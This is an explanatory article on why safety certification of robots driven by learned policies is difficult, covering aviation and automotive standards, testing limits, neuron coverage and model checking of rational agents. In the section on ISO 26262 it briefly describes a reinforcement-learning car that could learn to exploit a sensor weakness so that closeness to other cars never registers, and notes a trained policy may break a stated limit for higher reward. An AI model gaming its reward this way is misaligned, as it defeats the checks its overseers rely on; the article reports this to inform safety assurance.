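# Why the certification of autonomous robots struggled with learned policies

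## What certification asks of robot software, and what a learned policy is

Certification is an independent body's formal finding that a system meets the rules that apply to it. Airliners and most railway signalling must be certified before they carry passengers or enter service. When a system runs on software, examiners need evidence that the software will behave as required. For decades, that evidence usually consisted of linked records: written requirements, code that a reviewer could read, and tests. A growing number of robots now choose their movements with a *learned policy*, a model whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written line by line. A reviewer therefore can't trace the requirements through readable code to the tests. Testing alone doesn't solve this problem, because engineers had adopted linked records largely because they knew that tests could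 not provide enough evidence for the most dangerous systems.

### Who does what

Four parties share the work of certification. A regulator, backed by law, sets the rules. A standards body, usually a committee of experts, writes down methods for meeting them. The developer builds the system and assembles the evidence, and an assessor judges whether the evidence is good enough. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) describes this last judgement as legal rather than scientific. The assessor decides whether the system conforms to the regulations, which is a narrower question than whether it is safe.

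In US civil aviation the regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and the main software standard is DO-178C, which the standards body RTCA issued in December 2011. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises DO-178C as one acceptable way to comply with the regulations. A developer who uses it has to meet every objective that applies to the software and produce records to show this, from the first plans to the control of later changes. FAA staff or people the agency designates assess compliance. A developer may propose another method, which matters for learned components, but then has to persuade the regulator without the support of a recognised document.

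Most of the developed certification practice comes from aviation, because the rules for robots on the ground are less extensive. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, safety standards from the international standards body ISO for industrial and personal care robots cover physical matters such as collision forces and emergency stops, but not how a robot decides what to do. *Embodied AI* (2025), a policy paper, says it is an open question which regulator is responsible for robots in homes and public places, and calls it unrealistic to expect laboratories that now test materials and locking mechanisms to evaluate these robots.

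### Assurance levels, and where 10⁻⁹ comes from

An *assurance level* sets how much rigour a piece of software needs, based on how bad its failure would be. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, a computer turns the pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. If it sent wrong commands, the crew might be unable to keep flying and land, and the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) classes that kind of failure as catastrophic. The software must therefore meet Level A, the strictest level in DO-178C. Software whose worst failure would only slightly increase the crew's workload need only meet Level D, where the source code is not part of the approved design data.

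| Worst effect of a failure | Class | Allowed probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight extra workload for the crew | Minor | about 10⁻³ or less | D |
| Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | Major | about 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Large loss of safety margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people | Hazardous | about 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Multiple fatalities, usually with loss of the aircraft | Catastrophic | about 10⁻⁹ or less | A |

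The FAA traces the figure of one in a billion to rough estimates by British regulators certifying Concorde in the 1960s. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of those came from the aircraft's systems, so they set a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. Checking every hazard against a shared total proved impractical, so they assumed at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions per aircraft and gave each an equal share of the limit, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

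A maximum failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour is a reasonable requirement for an aircraft system. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that at this rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a one-in-ten chance of suffering the failure at least once in 30 years, and an airliner carries many such systems. Aviation authorities apply the requirement to failures whose rates engineers can estimate statistically, such as those caused by worn-out parts, but not to software errors. The authorities argued that nobody knew how to measure the risk of software errors, but Littlewood and Strigini thought it unreasonable to exempt that risk while quantifying every other risk on the aircraft.

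### What testing can show

Suppose failures arrive at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of running for n hours without one is e^(−λn). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁹, a tester has to run long enough that a system failing at exactly 10⁻⁹ would get through the test no more than one time in twenty:

e^(−n × 10⁻⁹) ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(20) × 10⁹ ≈ 3 × 10⁹ hours.

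A year has about 8,766 hours, so one unit would have to run without failure for some 340,000 years. Even 1,000 aircraft, each flying nine hours a day, would need around 900 years. A single failure during the test raises the required total to roughly 4.7 × 10⁹ hours. That figure assumes no one repairs the software, since the repaired version would be a new program.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long a tester should expect to wait for one failure if the failure probability is 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight, a case ten times stricter per hour. The expected wait is 10¹⁰ hours, which is 1.14 million years with a single unit on test and 114 years with 10,000 units.

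They then examined ways around the problem. One was to extrapolate from the history of bug fixing, since each repair should make the program fail less often. Butler and Finelli fitted such a model to an earlier experiment on six programs. For one program, the model predicted that the developer would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that the last would take about 340,000 years to appear (the match with the figure above is a coincidence). Another idea was to have several teams write the same program separately and use the majority output. If three versions each fail once in a million inputs, run once a second and fail independently, the combined system fails about once in 100 million hours. If they do not fail independently, it could fail as often as once in a hundred hours. Knight and Leveson had already tested for independence by running 27 versions on a million inputs, and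 had found far more shared failures than independence predicts. Proving independence at the level an airliner needs would take the same impossible test again, a situation Butler and Finelli called "a terrible bind".

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by a different method. They calculated that, for an observer who starts with no opinion about the software, the chance of it surviving another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). After a billion hours without failure, there is therefore an even chance that it will survive a second billion. Anyone who claims a median life of a million hours after a thousand hours of testing must more or less have believed the claim before the testing began.

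How much this matters depends on the reliability required and on the system. By Butler and Finelli's figures, a program that handles one input a month, and can be tested at a tenth of a second per input, could reach the target in 16 days, though few robots work at that pace. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, but conceded that it is unlikely to be practical in all. Looking back after two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, denied ever having set a fixed numerical ceiling. By then, cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, and the main doubt was whether to trust the simulator and the mechanism that decides which outputs count as correct. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety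 Critical Systems?*, asked directly whether less could be required of the software. British nuclear guidelines of the early 1990s assumed that safety-critical software would never do better than one failure in 10,000 demands, which pushes designers towards separate backup systems.

Aviation's standards committee looked for a numerical software requirement and gave up. It explained, in a passage quoted by Littlewood and Strigini, that no existing way of estimating software errors gave figures it could trust enough for certification, so it set objectives for the development work instead. The FAA still holds that exhaustive testing of a complex system is either impossible, because nobody can determine all its states, or impractical, because there would be too many tests. It therefore lets developers rely on *development assurance*, which is planned work to find and correct errors in requirements,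 design and code, with more of it where a failure would do more harm. IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial safety systems, recommends statistical testing, but *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that, according to the standard's own guidance, such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Evidence about how software was developed was never proof of safety either. If a method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, the formula in Littlewood and Strigini still gives a one-in-twelve chance that the eleventh will fall short. In 2011 they found little hard evidence that the recommended practices worked. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) still remarked on how often the expensive analyses behind claims of very rare accidents turn out to be wrong. The development records that learned policies later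 disrupted were therefore already a substitute for proof, as critics had said for years, though they did give assessors something to read.

### One rule, from requirement to test

A small example shows what the assessor reads. A warehouse robot must not run into things, so its developer writes a requirement: the robot shall stop if an obstacle is within 0.5 m. Before anyone writes code, a reviewer asks whether half a metre is enough. Suppose the robot travels at 1 m/s, takes 0.2 s to react and brakes at 2 m/s². It covers 0.2 m before the brakes bite and 0.25 m while they work, so it stops with 5 cm to spare. The reviewer also asks whether "within" includes exactly 0.5 m, and what should happen when the distance sensor returns nothing. The developer settles both points in a more detailed requirement, R1, and writes:

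```
if distance is None or distance <= 0.5:   # R1
    speed = 0
```

Four tests check that the robot stops at 0.49 m and 0.50 m, continues at 0.51 m, and stops when there is no reading. A *traceability* record links R1 to those two lines of code and to the four tests. The links can also be followed from code back to requirements, so a line with no requirement is easy to spot. A *structural coverage* measurement confirms that the tests exercised the code, including the case where the condition is false.

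Four tests are very few, and they are useful evidence only because anyone can read the code and see that it treats every distance up to 0.5 m alike. The result at 0.49 m therefore holds at 0.3 m too. Without the code, that inference would be unsafe. As Littlewood and Strigini stress, software in general does not guarantee that similar inputs lead to similar outputs, which is one reason it is harder to test than a steel beam.

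### What a learned policy is

A learned policy is a function from observations to actions, written a = π(o; θ). The observation o might be a camera image together with the angles of the robot's joints, and the action a might be a set of wheel speeds or a movement of the gripper. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ, often many millions of numbers. The function is typically a deep neural network, according to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026). An *end-to-end* policy maps raw sensor data to actions with no hand-designed modules in between.

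Two kinds of training are common. In *imitation learning*, people demonstrate the task, for instance by steering the robot remotely, and the training program adjusts θ until the policy's output for each recorded observation is close to what the demonstrator did. In *reinforcement learning*, the robot tries different actions, usually in simulation, a reward function scores the outcomes, and the training program adjusts θ to raise the total score over time.

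A learned policy differs from learned *perception*, and most certification research has dealt with perception. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, from the UK's defence research laboratory, Dstl, gives an example of each. Training data may express the idea that pictures like this one show cats, or the idea that a robot approaching an obstacle should slow down. The cat classifier is perception because its output describes the world, and a person can check each output against the truth. A network that estimates the distance to an obstacle is perception too, and its estimate could feed the two hand-written lines above, which would stay as readable as before. A policy replaces those lines. There is no true label to compare its output with, because whether slowing down was right depends on what happens next, and each action also changes what the robot will observe.

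When a learned policy replaces the warehouse robot's rule, requirement R1 can stay the same. To meet it, the developer collects demonstrations in which operators stop short of obstacles, or writes a reward that deducts points whenever the robot comes closer than 0.5 m. Neither method captures R1 exactly. If operators sometimes stop at 0.6 m and sometimes at 0.4 m, their demonstrations convey a less precise limit. A reward penalty competes with the points for finishing quickly, so training may produce a policy that occasionally breaks the limit because doing so earns a higher total reward. Dstl describes training data as expressing requirements only partially.

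After training, no line of code corresponds to R1, so the traceability record can link R1 only to the data or to the whole network. The policy may well pass all four tests, but passing at 0.49 m no longer shows that it would pass at 0.3 m, or at 0.49 m on a shinier floor, because nobody can tell from θ which situations the policy treats alike. The survey of formal methods lists poor interpretability and poor generalisation to unfamiliar settings among the well-known weaknesses of such policies, and notes that rewards and demonstrations have so far not fixed them.

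The remaining option is to supply inputs and check outputs without looking inside, which Butler and Finelli called testing a black box. *ROVER* (2025) proposes verifying robot policies this way. A regulator scores recorded runs against timed safety requirements and sends the designer recommendations for retraining.

Current research practice gives some idea of how many trials such tests take on real hardware. In one leading study described in the survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), researchers ran each policy 50 times per task and condition. The survey itself estimates that measuring a success rate to within ten points takes about 100 trials. *Physical AI* (2026) estimates that distinguishing a policy that succeeds 60% of the time from one that succeeds 70% of the time takes roughly 356 independent trials of each, and adds that robot trials may not be independent, since they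 share set-ups and operators. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports a statistical test that compares policies with up to 70% fewer trials by stopping early, but better statistics do little for rare failures. A hundred trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the policy fails less than about 3% of the time. Researchers run these trials to compare policies, not to certify them, and the trials fall far short of three billion hours.

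### Hazards that nobody listed

The paper trail also depends on someone having written down what could go wrong. Fisher and colleagues found three assumptions that existing approaches to certification often make:

1. there is a finite set of potential hazards and failures;
2. developers can identify all of them beforehand;
3. the set does not change over the system's life.

These assumptions are tolerable for a hand-written rule in a fenced-off warehouse aisle. The list might include a blind sensor, a worn brake and a person stepping out too late for the robot to stop, each with its own countermeasure. A robot that helps in people's homes strains the first two assumptions whatever its software, because nobody can foresee every situation it will meet. Learning adds uncertainty about the robot itself. If the robot keeps learning in use, the third assumption fails outright, because it may acquire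 behaviour that did not exist when the assessor signed. Many developers avoid that by freezing θ before release. This keeps the policy the same from day to day, but it doesn't help anyone predict what the policy will do in a situation missing from the list. Fisher and colleagues proposed dividing an autonomous system into three layers and verifying each with suitable methods.

Testing might therefore be enough to certify a learned policy whose failure would be serious but not disastrous. Showing a rate of one failure per million hours takes three million hours without a failure, which a hundred robots running round the clock would log in about three and a half years. Retraining the policy would restart the count. Analysts of self-driving cars later did a similar calculation in miles. For software as critical as an airliner's flight controls, black-box testing had been known since at least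 1993 to be impractical. Certifiers had relied instead on examining how people wrote the software, and training removed most of what they used to examine.

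## Which demands of existing standards a trained network could not meet

This problem was known decades before robots relied on neural networks. In *Safety critical neural networks* (1995), Morgan and Austin complained that nobody could specify a network in a way that was "not open to misinterpretation", although software engineers had methods for specifying ordinary programs that way. A year later, they and a colleague, Bedford, published requirements for a future standard for certifying neural networks in safety-critical uses, but no such standard had appeared by 2021.

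Austin later helped to criticise those requirements. Kurd, Kelly and Austin (2007), in *Developing artificial neural networks for safety critical systems*, pointed out that many of them concerned team management and coding, with no clear account of how they made a network's behaviour safer. The three proposed criteria for the behaviour itself, which Kurd and Kelly, in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, had first set out in 2003:

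- the network computes the intended function, or at least a safe part of it;
- its behaviour is predictable and repeatable, so new learning does not spoil what it already does correctly;
- it tolerates faulty inputs;
- it does not produce hazardous outputs.

A developer can partly prevent hazardous outputs by capping them from outside the network. But to show that the network computes the intended function, someone has to work out what function it computes, and Kurd and his co-authors did not accept testing alone as evidence of that. They proposed a hybrid network that starts from experts' knowledge, written as if-then rules. An algorithm converts the rules into a network, training refines it, and another algorithm turns the result back into rules that a safety analyst can read. For the warehouse robot, the experts would include the rule "if an obstacle is near, stop", and the analyst would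 check whether it was still intact in the rules extracted after training.

Kurd and Kelly's *Using Safety Critical Artificial Neural Networks in Gas Turbine Aero-Engine Control* (2005) applied the idea to jet engines. It suits problems that experts can already describe in rules, but they can't write such rules for reading camera images. Kurd and Kelly had also warned that constraining a network enough to argue for its safety might reduce its performance.

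In the 2000s, NASA flew a modified F-15 with neural networks that adjusted the controls to cope with simulated damage. Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, reported that no controller using learning algorithms had been deployed commercially, and blamed the certification process. The closest technique in service was gain scheduling, in which engineers work out settings for different flight conditions in advance and the controller switches between them.

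In a later study for NASA, *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems*, Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues (2015) wrote that civil aviation certification assumes developers completely specify and verify correct behaviour before the system operates. A controller that learns in flight can't satisfy this assumption, and freezing it still does not supply the complete specification. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe how Cofer's company then chose a small frozen network that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots, and agreed with the FAA on a method of compliance for that one function. The network was rated Level D because the pilot makes the decision. This level was a convenient starting point because DO-178C does not require structural coverage there.

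Industrial safety standards gave little guidance on AI. IEC 61508 grades safety functions from SIL 1, the least demanding, to SIL 4. Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, an article by a chip maker, reports that the standard's software part marks AI as "not recommended" above SIL 1 and is neutral at SIL 1. The entry is in a table of techniques for software architecture and covers only AI that corrects faults. A developer may still use a technique marked "not recommended" after justifying it to the assessor. KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, published in 2022 by a German commission on workplace safety standards, found no usable information on AI in IEC 61508 and no plan to add any in the revision then under way. In 2024, ISO and IEC put their guidance in a separate technical report, *Artificial intelligence*, which has an annex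 on IEC 61508. The railway software standard also has a table entry for AI. A 2026 draft amendment to that standard, *Railway Applications*, would acknowledge AI's potential, but only in areas that are not critical to safety.

### Counting techniques in the car standard

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, went through the standard for road vehicles technique by technique to see which existing demands a network could still meet. ISO 26262 has four assurance levels, from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest. For each level, its software part, Part 6, marks a technique as highly recommended, recommended or neither. Running independent copies of a function in parallel, for instance, is highly recommended at ASIL D, recommended at C and neither at A or B.

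Salay and colleagues counted 75 techniques in Part 6. Of these, 34 apply to software *units*, the individual components of a system, and the rest apply to its architecture. The unit-level techniques include ten design rules, eight methods of checking a unit against its safety requirements and three measures of test coverage. They assumed that people would still write the architecture by hand and train only individual units, since they advised against end-to-end learning. They then sorted the unit-level techniques into three groups.

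Most of the techniques that can be used on a network without changes treat the unit as a black box. In boundary-value analysis, a tester picks inputs on either side of a limit, such as 0.49 m and 0.51 m for the warehouse robot, and the procedure is the same whether code or a network produces the output. A few techniques involve the unit's internals. For example, a tester can inject faults into a network by breaking connections or changing weights at random, much as they would corrupt a variable in a program.

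Developers could use walk-throughs on a trained network after adapting them. In a walk-through, a programmer takes colleagues through the code step by step while they look for mistakes. Colleagues could not follow a list of weights this way, so the developer would need to show them something else, perhaps an explanation of how the network reached particular outputs.

One rule forbids programmers to use the same variable name for more than one purpose, because a reader might confuse them. This rule cannot apply to a trained network, which has no variable names in this sense.

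About 40% of the unit-level techniques (roughly 14 of the 34) did not apply, and the share was similar however strongly the standard recommended them. Many highly recommended techniques carried over unchanged, but mostly at the lower assurance levels. The techniques that still applied were therefore less helpful for components whose failure could kill someone than for those whose failure would cause a minor injury.

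Salay and colleagues also thought it unlikely that a better training set alone could bring the error rate down far enough for the higher levels, because the number of possible situations grows too quickly. A scene that can vary in ten respects, each with ten possible values, has ten billion combinations. They wanted the standard to require fault tolerance as well, such as two pedestrian recognisers built from different models and different data, with any disagreement treated as a possible failure. The two recognisers may well miss the same pedestrian, though, just as separately written programs often fail in the same cases.

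The 40% figure reflects which techniques a developer can carry out, but doesn't measure how much evidence each one provides. Losing the rule about variable names does no harm by itself, because the confusion it prevents can't arise. A technique that is still usable, however, may provide much less evidence than it used to. Anyone can still run the boundary tests on the warehouse robot's policy, but without readable code, the results are little evidence of how it behaves at other distances. Salay and colleagues suggested stating requirements in terms of their purpose, so that the standard would require accepted ways of making an implementation clearer instead of a particular naming rule. That helps only if such ways exist for networks, and in 2017 they were still a research topic.

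A follow-up came closer to measuring the loss. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, listed 83 methods in Part 6 (leaving out eight coding guidelines gives 75 again). They blamed two obstacles for most of the trouble: some functions have no complete specification, and people can't interpret a network. For each obstacle they worked out what share of the verification and testing methods would remain, counting a highly recommended method twice and a recommended one once:

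S(a) = Σ C(m) · R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a)

Here R is the weight of method m at assurance level a, and C is 1 if the method still works and 0 if it doesn't. Averaged over the four levels, the scores were:

| What the assessor has | Verification methods left | Testing methods left |
|---|---|---|
| A readable implementation but no specification | 50% | 52% |
| A specification but no readable implementation | 26% | 97% |

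Verification here means checking each step of the design against the step before, by methods such as inspection and formal analysis. An unreadable implementation rules out three-quarters of the verification methods but few of the testing methods. Salay and Czarnecki did not score a component with both problems, but its score in each category can't be higher than the lower of the scores for the two problems separately. At most about a quarter of the verification methods and half of the testing methods would therefore still be usable.

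Perception often has both problems. Nobody can completely define what a pedestrian looks like, though partial definitions are possible. Salay and colleagues, for example, suggested rejecting any "pedestrian" more than nine feet tall. The warehouse robot's policy has a clear requirement in R1, but nobody can read the network that is supposed to meet it.

The 2017 analysis also touched on decisions learned through reinforcement learning. If a car's reward function deducts points for driving too close to others, training might lead the car to exploit a weakness in its sensors so that the closeness never registers. Salay and colleagues thought this needed no new kind of hazard analysis, because an engineer can trace the behaviour to a fault in the reward function and ISO 26262 already covers hazards caused by faults. They saw a bigger gap in hazards that arise without a malfunction, for example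 when a driver trusts an automated steering function too much and stops watching the road. ISO 26262 left these out because it defined a hazard in terms of malfunction.

### What the aviation committees found

In 2019 SAE International, an engineering society, and EUROCAE, which writes European standards for aviation equipment, formed a joint committee on AI, known as G-34 at SAE and WG-114 at EUROCAE. Its statement of concerns, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), compared existing standards for aviation software, hardware and whole systems with the way developers typically build machine-learning systems. The committee concluded that the standards were inadequate and that the industry would need new means of compliance, Warwick reported in *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*. A later committee presentation, SAE International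 & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), reduced the concerns to three gaps: data stand in for requirements, people can't understand the design, and nobody can trace the design directly to the functions it is meant to perform.

*Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a survey by researchers at Airbus and the University of Toulouse, shows what replacing requirements with data involves. For an aircraft system that finds the runway in a camera image, no document could describe every way a runway might look in every kind of weather and light, through every slightly biased sensor. Developers therefore collect millions of images and hope these will complete the description. The assessor must then judge whether the images represent the *operational design domain*, the stated conditions in which the system is meant to work. Someone has to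 define that domain separately from the images, because if the images were the whole specification, even a bad set would be correct by definition.

A trained network is hard to certify even when the requirement is clear, because reviewers cannot read its design. In ordinary avionics, engineers break a requirement into smaller ones until each is simple enough to code, and a reviewer can check every step. Training produces the weights directly from the data, with no intermediate human decisions to review.

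The missing trace matters most for unintended behaviour, because developers can no longer find parts without a purpose by tracing them back to the requirements. Vidot and colleagues point out that training can introduce unexpected behaviour, for example through mislabelled images, and that the usual activities can neither measure nor prevent it. A developer therefore can't promise that a network has no unintended behaviour, which is one of the main assurances that the old records gave.

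Bezzecchi and colleagues add a practical concern. Engineers train a network on powerful computers and then convert it to run on a much smaller one in the aircraft. The conversion can introduce small discrepancies, so evidence about the trained model may not hold for the version on the aircraft.

Sources disagree about whether randomness is part of the problem. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) treats machine-learning output as non-deterministic by design, which would make repeating a test pointless as a check. Bezzecchi and colleagues say the outputs are neither random nor unpredictable. They are right about a frozen network, which ordinarily gives the same answer for the same image. Some robot policies choose among actions at random, but a developer can usually switch that off.

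Vidot and colleagues did not expect the regulations themselves to change, at least for networks that developers train on labelled examples and then freeze. European rules require a system to perform its intended function safely in all foreseeable conditions. Regulators can reasonably ask this of a network, but the industry lacked an accepted way to show that a network met the requirement. The survey covered only this kind of training, and the aviation committee also left reinforcement learning for a second issue of the standard it began to draft.

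### Neuron coverage

Researchers tried harder to build a direct substitute for structural coverage than for any other demand. In aviation, this demand starts at Level C, where tests must execute every statement in the program. At Level B, they must also take every decision both ways, and at Level A, they must show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. The warehouse robot's rule has two conditions: the sensor returns nothing, or the distance is at most 0.5 m. If nobody had tested a missing reading, a Level A measurement would reveal the gap. The developer would then have to add a test or, if no requirement called for that condition, either add the requirement or remove the code.

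Measuring code coverage is useless for a network because the program that runs it is little more than a loop of multiplications and additions, and every input goes through all of it. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that a single test case can give 100% coverage.

In 2017 Pei, Cao, Yang and Jana proposed counting neurons instead of lines of code, as part of a testing tool called DeepXplore. A neuron is a small unit that adds up weighted inputs and passes on a number. It counts as covered if that number exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test:

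neuron coverage = neurons that exceed the threshold in at least one test / all neurons

The analogy is appealing because a neuron that never becomes active, like a line of code that never runs, might hide a fault. Other researchers soon refined the idea. Some divided each neuron's range of outputs into bands and required tests to reach every band, and others adapted the Level A measure to pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers.

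A network with two neurons is enough to show what can go wrong. Suppose the warehouse robot's speed, in metres per second, depends on the distance d to an obstacle:

```
h1 = max(0, d - 0.5)
h2 = max(0, 0.5 - d)
speed = h1 + h2
```

Suppose a network with two neurons sets a robot's speed from its distance to an obstacle. The first neuron correctly makes the robot go faster when the way is clear. The second should have no effect on speed, but training has given it the wrong weight. A tester tries 1.5 m, where the robot moves at 1 m/s, and 0.49 m, where it moves at 0.01 m/s, slowly enough to pass as stopped. Each neuron's output has risen above zero in one of these tests, so at a threshold of zero, neuron coverage is 100%. Yet the tester has not found that the robot drives forward at 0.4 m/s when it is 0.1 m from the obstacle.

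Checking that tests execute every line of an ordinary program can expose gaps, although it does not prove the program correct. A programmer wrote each line for a reason, so an unexecuted line points to a missing test, a missing requirement or code that should not be there. No one put an individual neuron in a trained network for a comparable reason. If a neuron stays inactive during testing, a tester who finds an input that activates it learns very little about which requirement, if any, the test has checked.

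Experiments supported the doubts about structural coverage. In 2019, Li and colleagues argued in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* that much of the apparent success of coverage came from adversarial inputs, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. A search for such inputs will find errors whether or not they are related to coverage. With natural inputs, Li and colleagues found no strong correlation between a test set's coverage and the number of errors it exposed.

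In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada and colleagues modified programs that generate adversarial inputs so that they would also increase neuron coverage, then compared the resulting test sets. The sets with higher coverage detected fewer defects, contained less natural-looking inputs, and produced answers from the network that were more skewed towards particular outputs. An assessor who demanded high neuron coverage could therefore end up with a worse set of tests.

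### What researchers studied instead

By 2020 there was a large literature on trained networks and safety, but little of it dealt directly with certification. In *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems*, Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) reviewed work published between January 2015 and September 2020. They cut 13,464 search results to 213 papers by removing duplicates and screening for relevance and quality, then added four that other papers often cited. Of these 217 papers, only 14 proposed a direct way to certify a system. Most of the others addressed a single problem, such as making a network less sensitive to unusual inputs, in a general setting, without covering all the requirements of a standard for a particular use.

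The search favoured cars and aircraft, using terms such as "automotive" and "avionic", and the reviewers excluded techniques that could not apply to transport, so the count is weak evidence about factory or household robots. They also left out position papers, which probably included some proposals for new standards. Even with a generous allowance for both, direct certification would remain a small part of the field. Companies wrote or collaborated on 40% of the papers, so a lack of interest from industry does not explain the small share.

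Most of the test problems had little to do with robotics. The most common datasets were image collections such as MNIST, which contains handwritten digits 28 pixels square, and CIFAR, which contains small colour pictures of animals and vehicles. Tambon and colleagues attributed their popularity to the fact that experiments on such small images are quick and need little computing power. Outside computer vision, researchers most often used ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. About 27 of the papers (just over 12%) studied reinforcement learning, many of them with self-driving cars in mind.

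## Keeping decisions in code that can be read and proved

A group of British researchers thought that robots could avoid much of this trouble. They wanted a robot's important decisions to be made by a component whose reasoning an examiner could inspect, with learning confined to narrower jobs such as recognising objects. A requirement like R1 could then still be traced to a readable line of code, even if the camera software was opaque.

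Much of the work took place in four research hubs that the British government funded from 2017 to develop robots for dangerous places. RAIN (Robotics and AI for Nuclear) and the National Centre for Nuclear Robotics (NCNR) dealt with nuclear sites, ORCA with offshore energy and FAIR-SPACE with space missions. A broader national programme, Trustworthy Autonomous Systems, followed in 2020.

The researchers mainly argued that certifiers sometimes need to know why a system did something as well as what it did. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a car that breaks the speed limit. It may have the wrong value for the limit, or it may have calculated that speeding briefly is the only way to avoid a crash. A record of the car's speed looks the same in both cases, but the first is a fault and the second may be what the designers intended. An examiner can sometimes inspect the software to find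 out which happened, which isn't possible with a human driver.

### Checking what an agent will decide

These researchers favoured a *rational agent*, a program organised around beliefs, goals and plans. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) describes one for a rover that patrols a store of low-level nuclear waste. The rover takes radiation readings at a series of waypoints, keeps a set distance from the steel drums and avoids highly radioactive areas if it can. Its "beliefs" are stored statements about the world, such as "waypoint B is hot", which other software derives from the sensors. Its "desires" are long-term goals, and its "intentions" are the goals it is currently pursuing. People write the plans in advance, and the agent picks one according to its beliefs.

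Suppose the rover has to take a reading at waypoint B, or at C if B is too radioactive. In a much simplified program, the agent updates `hot_B` from the sensors at the start of every cycle and then runs three lines:

```
if plan is None and not hot_B: plan = "B"
if plan is None and hot_B:     plan = "C"
step_towards(plan)
```

The safety engineer wants to know that the rover never takes a step towards B while it believes B is hot. In *temporal logic*, a notation for statements about how things change over time, this becomes:

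G ( believes(hot_B) → ¬ does(step towards B) )

G means "always", the arrow means "implies" and ¬ means "not". A *model checker* then tests the property against everything the program could do:

1. It starts with no plan and considers both possible sensor results, B hot and B not hot.
2. For each result it runs one cycle, then records the agent's beliefs, its plan and what the rover did.
3. From each new combination it tries both sensor results again, skipping any combination it has already explored.
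4. It stops when there are no new combinations left, or when it finds a step that breaks the property. In that case it prints the sequence of events that led there.

This program fails in the second cycle. At first B is not hot, so the agent adopts the plan for B and the rover takes a step. Then the sensors report that B is hot, but the agent already has a plan, so neither of the first two lines applies and the rover takes another step towards B. The developer can fix this with a new first line:

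```
if plan == "B" and hot_B: plan = None
```

On a second run, the property holds in every combination the program can reach. A tester might well have found the same mistake, but the model checker also shows that no other sequence of sensor results, however long, breaks the rule.

Real agents are larger, but the method is the same. Luckcuck and colleagues propose an agent language called GWENDOLEN, which has its own model checker, AJPF. They suggest checking, for example, that the agent will eventually believe it has reached its goal. AJPF examines the program that will run on the robot, so nobody has to show separately that a simplified model matches the program. But checking real code can be slow and complicated, according to Fisher and colleagues.

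A proof of this kind covers the agent's beliefs, which may be false. If the radiation sensor fails, the rover can drive to a hot waypoint without violating the property. The proof also covers only the properties somebody thought to specify. If C were hot too, the model checker would not flag the rover going there, because the property mentions only B. Fisher and colleagues describe model checking as "garbage-in, garbage-out" for this reason.

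The same stored beliefs and plans let the software explain the rover's decisions. If an operator asks why the rover went to C instead of B, the software can look up the belief that triggered the change. If an inspector asked why the rover can't go to a point close to a drum, the agent would test the instruction internally without moving the rover and report which rule blocked it. In 2022 this was still a design that Luckcuck and colleagues had yet to build.

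### Reactions, rules and principles

An agent that always follows its rules will sometimes do the wrong thing. The three layers proposed by Fisher and colleagues therefore separate ordinary rule-following from the rare cases in which a rule should be overridden.

| Layer | What it handles | Example from flying | Main ways to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Continuous low-level responses to the surroundings | Autopilot | Theorem proving; model checking of simplified models |
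| Rules | Normal situations that written rules cover | Rules of the air | Model checking, theorem proving, static analysis |
| Principles | Unexpected situations in which a rule may have to give way | Airmanship | Model checking of rational agents |

In theorem proving, a specialist builds a mathematical proof and a computer checks it. Static analysis tools scan a program for common mistakes without running it.

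Fisher and colleagues illustrate the principles layer with a drone that is about to crash. Its rules forbid it to cross a boundary, but the land beyond is empty and its own side is full of people. The drone should warn air traffic control and cross. If the agent's priorities are written down explicitly, a model checker can establish whether it will always follow them.

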